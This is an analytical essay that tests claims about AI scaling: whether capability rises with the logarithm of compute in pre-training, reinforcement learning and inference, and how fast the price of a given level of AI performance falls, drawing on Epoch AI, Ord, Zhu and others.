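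Some of the scatter comes from errors in the compute estimates. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch multiplies the two numbers together and then by six. It can also multiply the hours of chip time by the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed actually used. For Llama 3-70B, the first method gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second gives 9.8 × 10²⁴. For GPT-4, Epoch's 90 per cent interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fivefold range that corresponds to about 9 points on the GPQA slope.

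Developers also depart from the best split on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. Llama 3-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with the best split could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute. Llama 3-8B therefore looks inefficient on a plot against training compute, although Meta was probably saving on the cost of running it.

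### Separating compute from better methods

DeepSeek-V2 also benefited from nearly a year of new methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods raise the performance achievable with a fixed amount of compute. In a plot of capability against compute, the slope therefore overstates the effect of compute if the sample contains only the best model of each year, but it can understate the effect if the sample mixes large old models with small new ones.

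A tester therefore needs to know how fast methods improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the yearly rate is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues, who split the growth of METR's time horizon between compute and methods, estimate algorithmic progress at 3.6-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. Ho and colleagues, who developed the ECI's method, attribute 0.30 units of yearly capability growth to software and 0.27 to compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, that ratio implies algorithmic progress of about 5.3-fold a year.

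Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor, which was independent of scale, was only about 2.6 over the eleven years, or 1.1 a year.

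Each estimate implies that compute accounts for a different share of progress. The share is the logarithm of compute growth divided by the sum of the logarithms of compute growth and algorithmic progress. The table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year throughout.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part | 1.1-fold | 94% |
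| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 60% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.6-fold | 54% |
| Ho and colleagues | 5.3-fold | 47% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, top of the interval | 37-fold | 29% |

The slope in Altman's formula shrinks in proportion. If the best models gain 20 ECI points while training compute grows tenfold, compute accounts for 12 of those points in the second row and 6 in the last. The relationship could be logarithmic in both cases, but an investor who paid for ten times the compute would gain half as many points in the last row as in the second.

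Research on individual innovations also undermines the idea of a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data is equivalent to 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, but 4 times for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. When a method helps more on larger training runs, no formula can cleanly attribute the gain to either the method or the compute.

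### GPT-5 and the missing estimates

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 about half a year later. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute, yet it went to the top of the ECI. If training compute were the only resource that mattered, GPT-4.5 would have scored higher.

Better methods could explain a modest saving in compute. Over half a year, progress of 2.7-fold a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, and progress of 5.3-fold a year cuts it by 2.3. If GPT-5 used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, it should be slightly weaker than GPT-4.5 at the first rate and slightly stronger at the second. The real ratio is not public. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord suggests that GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than OpenAI's usual pre-training runs (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). If GPT-5 was a run of the usual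 size, methods would have had to improve tenfold in half a year to match GPT-4.5, or a hundredfold a year, which is above the top of Whitfill's interval.

More likely, OpenAI moved resources into things that a plot of pre-training compute doesn't show, chiefly reinforcement learning and letting the model work for longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-4.5's technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. GPT-5 is therefore evidence against a version of the first observation that counts only training compute, but it is compatible with Altman's wording, which covers the resources used to "train and run" a model.

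Which compute a tester counts also matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute. The rest goes to work such as experiments, whose results inform the final model. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the outputs of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch notes that the smaller model's compute therefore implicitly includes the larger one's.

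The test has up-to-date capability scores for its vertical axis, but there appear to be no public estimates of training compute, its horizontal axis, for the closed frontier models of 2026. In a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a staff member had already said that compute data was much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, but none of its ten most recent entries, up to 18 November 2026, estimates the training compute of a closed model.

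Chip sales are a poor substitute because developers also use the chips to serve customers, and outsiders don't know how the split between training and serving has changed. Epoch finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs had grown at that rate instead of 4.5-fold, compute's share of progress would fall from 60 to 48 per cent, using the 2.7-fold estimate.

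### Data as a resource

The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a shortage of text. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the new fit, its reducible loss is about 0.075, of which 0.044 comes from its finite size and 0.031 from its finite data. If Meta could find no more text and spent all further compute on larger models, the first tenfold increase would remove 32 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, the second 21 per cent and the third 12 per cent. With enough text, each would remove 34 per cent. The shortage has little effect on the first increase because the model already had nearly 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the best ratio.

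Running out of data would therefore bend the line even on the scale where the logarithm claim is exact. Keeping the line straight requires about three times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute, which means about 16 trillion tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP and 50 trillion at 10²⁷. Ord expects pre-training's share of compute to shrink as high-quality text runs out.

Developers can train on the same text more than once, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the formula in which repeated tokens have diminishing value. Better text also helps. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that models write. It would raise D, but Hoffmann's exponents come from ordinary text and may not apply to it. Running a model to produce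 synthetic data also takes compute, which a fair test would add to the horizontal axis.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord accepts the scaling laws but objects to calling them good news. In his essay for Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent, the compute required then grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. He notes that powers above three are rare in computer science, and that a problem whose compute requirements grew as the twentieth power would rarely count as tractable. Ord adds that Chinchilla's results make things worse, because their curve isn't straight even on logarithmic axes.

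Accounting for the floor answers part of this. Kaplan's formula treats all loss as removable, but in Hoffmann's even a perfect model would have a loss of E, so the right target is to halve the reducible loss rather than the total. By the new fit, that takes 49 times the compute, far less than a million times. The floor also bends the curve on Ord's logarithmic axes, and subtracting it leaves a nearly straight line. Ord's main point still holds, though, because three halvings in a row would take more than 100,000 times the compute.

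Ord also argues that better methods only reduce the resources needed by a constant factor, without improving the poor scaling. Gundlach's results suggest otherwise, since most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could account for, such as those from Chinchilla, depended on scale.

His own reconciliation is that progress per year has been impressive while progress per dollar has not. Laboratories had room to multiply their spending thousands of times, and the possible benefits justified doing so. In the February 2026 discussion, he expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will keep holding, because he thinks scaling can stop being worth the money even if they do.

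*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, replies that someone could have made the same argument in 2023, before developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer running times. It adds that methods improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if spending stopped growing as a share of the economy. By the new fit, each tenfold increase would remove a third of the reducible loss. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) also attributes continued progress under diminishing returns to repeated gains in efficiency.

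The reply depends on methods continuing to improve at that pace without a rising research budget, but the threefold rate comes from years when budgets grew quickly. Tadepalli points out that researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text and correcting the balance between model size and data. Ord accepts that new kinds of scaling may keep arriving, much as Moore's law continued through a series of different technologies. He and his critics mostly disagree about how likely that is.

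## Testing the logarithm claim on inference compute and reinforcement learning

The two newer kinds of spending that probably put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5 both count as resources in Altman's formula.

In reinforcement learning, a model that has finished pre-training attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Over many rounds it learns ways of reasoning that lead to right answers, and more compute allows more rounds.

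A user can also use more compute after training, either by letting the model write a longer chain of thought or by having it attempt the same problem many times and choosing among the answers with a vote, a scoring program or an automatic check.

### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) presented o1 with two charts that plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. The compute was used for reinforcement learning in the left chart and for the trained model's reasoning at test time in the right. The dots lie close to a straight line in both charts, which fits Altman's first observation if accuracy is the measure of intelligence.

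OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes. The logarithmic spacing is still visible, so a reader can work out that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase, but not where the increase starts or what it cost. An increase from $1,000 to $100,000 would look the same as one from $1 million to $100 million. OpenAI also gives no token counts for the left-hand chart. If the model wrote longer answers as training went on, some of the gain in that chart came from inference compute.

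### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Toby Ord saw that the two slopes could be compared without the missing numbers. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, reasons as follows:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute takes o1 from about 20 to about 80 per cent.
2. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning takes it only from about 33 to about 66 per cent, which is roughly half the slope.
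3. At half the slope, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so four instead of two. That is a 10,000-fold increase.

He checks this against a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. Accuracy on the chart rises from about 26 to 88 per cent as compute grows by four orders of magnitude, but the compute axis is again unexplained. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it almost certainly shows only reinforcement learning compute, because the weakest version of o1 on the chart still scores around 25 per cent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total compute would have done very badly on the AIME.

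The estimate depends somewhat on the scale. Ord assumes that the straight lines are the middle of an S-curve, in which case the logit scale is better for extending them. The table shows how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to take a model from 20 to 80 per cent, calculated from Ord's readings with and without the logit scale.

| Chart | Rise in accuracy | Growth in compute | Needed if accuracy is linear | Needed if the logit is linear |
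|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

All four results are within about a factor of two of 10,000, so the choice of scale makes little difference. Errors in reading the chart matter more. If the o1 line runs from 30 to 69 per cent, the answer in the fourth column falls to 1,200, and if it runs from 36 to 63 per cent, the answer is 28,000.

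Ord also checks his rule that ten times the reinforcement learning should improve performance about as much as three times the inference compute. OpenAI has said that o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. Ord finds the same gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this fits the rule only if reinforcement learning increased tenfold again, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much went into GPT-5.

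Ord then extends the rule to pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pre-training compute. He cites two estimates that the same gain would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that ten times the inference compute is worth between three and ten times the pre-training compute. The same calculation with that range gives anything from 10,000 to more than 200 million times the reinforcement learning compute.

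### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). He thinks the 10,000-fold figure rests on very little data, because Ord took the slopes from a handful of points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Such slopes also often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

His stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. He points to a 2025 study in which a newer reinforcement learning recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common older one. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's line would shrink the 10,000-fold increase to its square root, 100-fold, making reinforcement learning as efficient to scale as inference. Denain concedes that the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. He suspects that OpenAI had little reason to economise early on, because reinforcement learning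 was a small part of its training bill, and that methods have improved considerably since.

Denain agrees with much of Ord's case, including that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching a model to use longer outputs. But he adds that reinforcement learning also makes possible some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference, so the exchange rate between the two can't hold for every task. A model with no reinforcement learning won't catch up with o3 just by writing a hundred times as much. He also expects the higher cost of inference to be temporary, since the cost of reaching a given result falls quickly.

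Neither of them disputes that reinforcement learning at first gave a good return for little compute. If it starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, a developer can multiply it by ten and still use only 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
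| 0.1 | 1 | 82% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 times |

If every row in this table added the same number of points to a benchmark, scores plotted against total training compute would rise almost vertically and then flatten, even though the return to reinforcement learning had not changed. Testing whether that return is logarithmic therefore requires plotting scores against reinforcement learning compute alone.

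Few developers publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that it had spent about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Estimates vary even for DeepSeek, which discloses more than most. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for its R1 model cost about 20 per cent as much as pre-training, while the 2025 study that Denain cites gives 3.75 per cent for the sister model R1-Zero.

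### Whether the curves level off

That study is the largest public experiment on the subject. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on it, most of the team while at Meta. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They describe the score R at compute C by

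R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

- **R₀** is the score at the start.
- **A** is the ceiling, the score that endless training would approach.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the score climbs.

This is an S-curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis. If p = (R − R₀)/(A − R₀) is the share of the possible gain the model has made so far, the formula rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = B ln(C/C_mid). The left side, the logit of p, therefore rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Altman's formula holds exactly on that scale, but the tester has to estimate the ceiling A, as with the floor E for prediction loss.

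The main experiment trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 hours of chip time. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted that the score would level off at 0.645, and in the second half it did level off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's predicted ceiling to 0.74 but did not change the S-curve's.

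Altman uses "continuous" and "predictable" together, but these results show that gains can be predictable without being continuous. The gains in this run were highly predictable, and the curve correctly predicted that they would run out. With B at about 2, roughly the value for the best recipe, a model goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total gain while compute grows only ninefold.

The ceiling can change, however. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setting by doing the last step of the model's arithmetic at higher precision. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model outperformed the small one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Other changes, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better with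 little compute fell behind with more, so a tester who compares methods only on small runs may pick the wrong one.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) instead fits a log-linear relation between test loss and resources, using 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family fine-tuned on over 50,000 mathematics problems. It too finds saturation, in how efficiently the models learn.

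In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99 per cent of the variance on average. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated it.

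The evidence that reinforcement learning has logarithmic returns comes from the range of data where a logarithm and a saturating curve look the same. Cheng and colleagues prove that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. Either would produce a straight line on a chart like o1's, which covers a hundredfold increase in compute and never gets near 0 or 100 per cent accuracy. The formulas imply different gains from the next tenfold increase, and so whether a developer should pay for it, but only a longer run can show which is right.

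On present evidence, performance in a single run on a fixed set of problems tends to level off, at a point that depends on the recipe and the model. OpenAI's o3 line kept climbing over four orders of magnitude of compute, but it combines results from two models, and OpenAI may have changed the method or the problems in between. If it did, the gains reflect better methods as well as more compute.

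### What many attempts can buy

A model's benchmark score can rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts it gets, even when the model itself doesn't improve. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time it tries, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty, where p is 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, the model solves 3 per cent of them with one attempt per problem, and 19, 43, 68 and 91 per cent with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

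Ord makes the same comparison with real data in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He notes that a team also got roughly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent by running models up to thousands of times per problem. He guesses that o1 does better than this repeated sampling, but says OpenAI's charts provide little evidence either way. A straight line is therefore weak support for the claim that spending buys intelligence. Ord would say the spending buys time to work on the problem, although under Altman's wording that can count as intelligence.

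The invented benchmark also assumes that the right answer can be recognised when it appears. In programming, a computer can run the tests, and in formal mathematics it can check the proof. Elsewhere, the user has to choose an answer without knowing whether it is right. METR quotes a finding from the same repeated-sampling experiments that the answers chosen by voting or by scoring models stop improving after several hundred attempts, while the share of problems with at least one right answer keeps rising.

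OpenAI's figures for o1 show how much scores depend on how the final answer is selected. On the 15-question AIME, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers with one attempt at each question. A vote among 64 attempts raised this to 12.5, and choosing the best of 1,000 with a trained scoring program raised it to 13.9. The vote added about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, compared with 30 on the right-hand o1 chart. Going from 64 to 1,000 attempts added about 8 points per tenfold increase, but OpenAI also changed the selection method, so the three scores don't belong to one curve.

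In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 with further training scored 213 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. Choosing those submissions at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The increase from 156 to 362 is about 90 points for each tenfold increase in submissions, but it depends on the contest's grader to identify the correct ones, so a user without such a grader can't get the same gain.

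Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts also overlap. Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised the score on a single attempt but often lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a planning puzzle that the original model almost never solved, training raised both scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for a single attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024 attempts. A test of reinforcement learning that shows a gain with one attempt per problem may therefore show a loss with a thousand.

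### Two cases with known spending

Testing Altman's claim about "arbitrary amounts of money" requires cases in which the amount spent is known. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported on o3-preview, an early version of o3. ARC Prize is the organisation behind ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles that people find easy. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model with 6 attempts per task and again with 1,024, and the second setting used 172 times as much compute as the first.

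On 100 private tasks, the cheaper setting scored 75.7 per cent and cost $2,680, or about $27 a task. The more expensive setting scored about 88 per cent. It used 172 times as much compute for a gain of about 12 percentage points, or about 5.5 points for each tenfold increase.

Much of this slowdown could come from the ceiling, because a model at 76 per cent can gain at most 24 more points. On the logit scale, which corrects for that, o3-preview gained 0.38 per tenfold increase in compute, while o1 gained 1.39 on its inference chart. The return for o3-preview was still only about a quarter as large, though on a different test. The comparison is also noisy, because with 100 tasks, chance alone could easily move either score by three or four points.

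The dollar figures are doubtful too. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives a later estimate of about $200 a task for the cheaper setting, based on the price of a similar OpenAI model. If both settings cost seven times as much as ARC Prize thought, both points move the same distance along the logarithmic axis, and the slope doesn't change.

Spending more clearly improved o3's results, and the gains continued across two orders of magnitude. But two settings are too few to show whether the gains follow a straight line or a flattening curve. The comparison with o1 that many people drew from the same chart is also unreliable. Ord points out that even the lower-compute o3 setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low-compute setting, and that OpenAI had tuned o3 for this benchmark. A fair comparison would run both models at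 the same budgets and include repeated attempts by a plain model as a baseline.

The other case is at the edge of what AI can do. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so selection isn't an issue. The score also can't be near its ceiling. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, scored 3 per cent, solving 2 of the 68 problems.

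At $300 a problem, the whole set costs at most $20,400 per model, so Astra's two solutions cost no more than about $10,000 each. Results from a single budget can't show how the score changes with spending. The score itself is also imprecise, since 2 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* adds that having to write proofs in Lean is an extra burden, so models might solve more problems for the same money if they could write ordinary proofs.

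Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the problems solved by 29 October 2026, by people or machines, so they were not all out of reach. Comparing that count with the 2 doesn't show the effect of spending more, because the 17 include anyone's work with any method, and the AI companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them. The missing experiment is to give the same model the same 68 problems with $3,000 each, at a cost of up to $204,000, and see how many more it solves.

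## Testing the tenfold fall on the price of tokens

Altman's second observation is easier to test than his first, because developers publish their prices. Anyone can look up a model's price per token and benchmark score, then calculate how the price of achieving that score has changed. But estimates of the yearly fall range from 7 per cent to 900-fold, mainly because researchers have tracked different things.

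### The 150-fold example

Altman's example is a 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. An Epoch AI study of token prices, with data to early 2025, includes the prices needed to check this figure. The study gives blended prices per million tokens, an average of the input and output prices weighted three to one.

| Model | Date | Blended price | Times cheaper than GPT-4 | Fall per year |
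|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5 | 4-fold |
| GPT-4o, newer version | August 2024 | $4.38 | 9 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 143 | 40-fold |

GPT-4o was 5 to 9 times cheaper than GPT-4, not 150 times. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o. Altman doesn't show his calculation, so this is an inference, but the separate input and output prices support it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives input prices of $30 for GPT-4 and $0.15 for GPT-4o mini. Combining these with Epoch's blended prices gives output prices of about $60 and $0.60. With four parts input to one part output, the blended prices are $36 and $0.24, a 150-fold drop. For GPT-4o at its May 2024 prices, the drop is between four- and sixfold at any ratio of input to output.

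Whether the example supports the claim depends on which model is used. If a price drop of fivefold to twentyfold a year counts as support, the drop to the original GPT-4o is just below that range and the drop to GPT-4o mini is far above it.

The comparison with GPT-4o mini is only fair if the smaller model was as good as GPT-4. Epoch's data cover five benchmarks on which GPT-4 has a score, and GPT-4o mini at least equalled it on four:

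- **MATH Level 5** (hard competition problems): 48 per cent, against 23 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.
- **Arena rating** (visitors' votes): 1,273, against 1,186.
- **GPQA Diamond** (graduate-level science): at least GPT-4's 33 per cent.
- **HumanEval** (short programming tasks): at least GPT-4's 67 per cent.

GPT-4o mini fell short of GPT-4 only on the fifth benchmark, the broad knowledge test MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86 per cent. The cheapest model to reach that score by mid-2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19. That was 17 times cheaper than GPT-4, a fall of about elevenfold a year, which is close to the tenfold Altman claims.

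### Following the cheapest model at a fixed score

The MMLU calculation is a small example of the fixed-capability method, which most studies of AI prices use. A researcher takes the models in order of release, keeps each one that reaches the chosen score at a lower price than every model before it, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. For GPT-4's MMLU score, this leaves GPT-4 at $37.50, GPT-4 Turbo at $15.00, GPT-4o at $7.50, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and, in February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. The fitted price falls about 16-fold a year.

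*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) gave the same tenfold figure three months before *Three Observations* appeared. Appenzeller wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups and so has an interest in the answer. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only public model that could score 42 per cent on MMLU, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small Llama model matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83 per cent, the price fell about 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, or roughly twelvefold a year.

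Appenzeller looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, on a single benchmark that he admits developers can train for. He also thought the price decline might slow, because some of its causes can't be repeated indefinitely. One is quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model much cheaper to run but leaves little to gain from further quantisation.

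Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and to many different scores, each a record when a model first reached it. The rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Even among the results for GPT-4's own scores, the rate varies greatly with the benchmark. The rates in the last column come from the slopes of Epoch's fitted lines.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it by February 2025 | Fall per year |
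|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 | 16-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, $0.10 | 37-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, $0.12 | 40-fold |
| MATH Level 5 | 23% | Phi 4, $0.12 | 73-fold |
| Arena rating | 1,186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, $0.07 | 76-fold |

All five rates are above tenfold, so on this evidence Altman's claim was cautious. But matching one score is a weak test of whether two models are equally good. Three months after GPT-4 came out, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo passed GPT-4's score on HumanEval at less than a tenth of the price, though hardly anyone who used both would have called them equally good.

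The 900-fold figure is especially doubtful. It appears to come from GPT-4o's score of 53 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The cheapest price for a model scoring at least that well fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, a 62-fold drop in seven months, and the yearly rate extends that trend to a full year. The trend line has only four points. The last is Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly 53 per cent on a test where Epoch AI puts the standard error at around 3 points. If Phi 4 had scored 52, it would have dropped out, and the next cheap models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Refitting the line with those two instead gives about 150-fold a year, a sixth of the original rate.

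At the other end, the ninefold rate is for the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU score, which fell from $2.00 to $0.07 over 19 months. That series is longer, and its starting model was already cheap.

The fastest price drops all began after January 2024, and using only data from then on raises the median rate from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch said it was less clear that these drops would persist. It also noted that tuning models to well-known benchmarks seems to have become more common since 2024, which would make cheap models look better than they are during the period when prices seemed to fall fastest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarizes the same study as a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and its forecast of very cheap AI depends on the trends continuing.

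PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes Stanford's AI Index for a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch's series for GPT-3.5 on MMLU starts and ends with the same prices and dates, so the AI Index and Epoch probably share their data and are not independent evidence. The end points alone imply a fall of about 21-fold a year, while Epoch's fitted line falls about 16-fold a year, because GPT-3.5's starting price was well above the line. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score.

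### Price indices for the whole market

The cheapest model at a given score may be one that few people use. Statistical agencies have two main ways of measuring how prices have changed across a whole market.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price from month to month. A new product counts only from its second month, when it has an earlier price to compare with. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, then uses that estimate to calculate how the price of a constant level of quality has changed.

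Suppose three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 sell for $2, $4 and $8 in January. In July their developers launch replacements at the same prices, each a point more capable than the model it replaces, and withdraw the old models a month later. No model's price has changed, so the matched-model index doesn't move. But a capability of 2 now costs $2 instead of $4, so the hedonic index has halved.

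Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built both kinds of index for text and code models. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. For quality, he combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number per model, with a formula much like the one behind the ECI. The two rank models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. His hedonic index uses the 500 models that have both a price and a capability estimate, and he fits

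log p = α + βθ + δ_t + error,

where p is a model's blended price and θ its capability. β is the extra price, in logs, that sellers charge for each unit of capability. δ_t is different for each month t, and tracks how the price of a fixed capability changes over time. α is a constant.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model price index fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or 7 per cent, and his main hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40 per cent. The hedonic fall is 1.7-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold (0.11 to 0.89 in logarithms). Even the upper end of that interval is far below Altman's tenfold fall, which would be 2.30 on the logarithmic scale.

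The fall came from much better models, though average posted prices per token rose slightly. In the formula, the change in δ is the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by about one standard deviation a year, which comes to 0.58 when multiplied by β, so δ fell by 0.51 a year. The matched-model index misses this fall because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale.

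The fall was uneven. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. In 2025 the index fell by 0.81, or about 2.2-fold in eleven months. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Seven months is too short to tell whether the fall has paused or ended, especially when a single month with good new releases can move the index by a fifth.

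An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and gave a rate of 0.73. Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, which brought in a largely different set of listings. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price did not change. Because a change in listings can look like a change in prices, he ended the main series in July.

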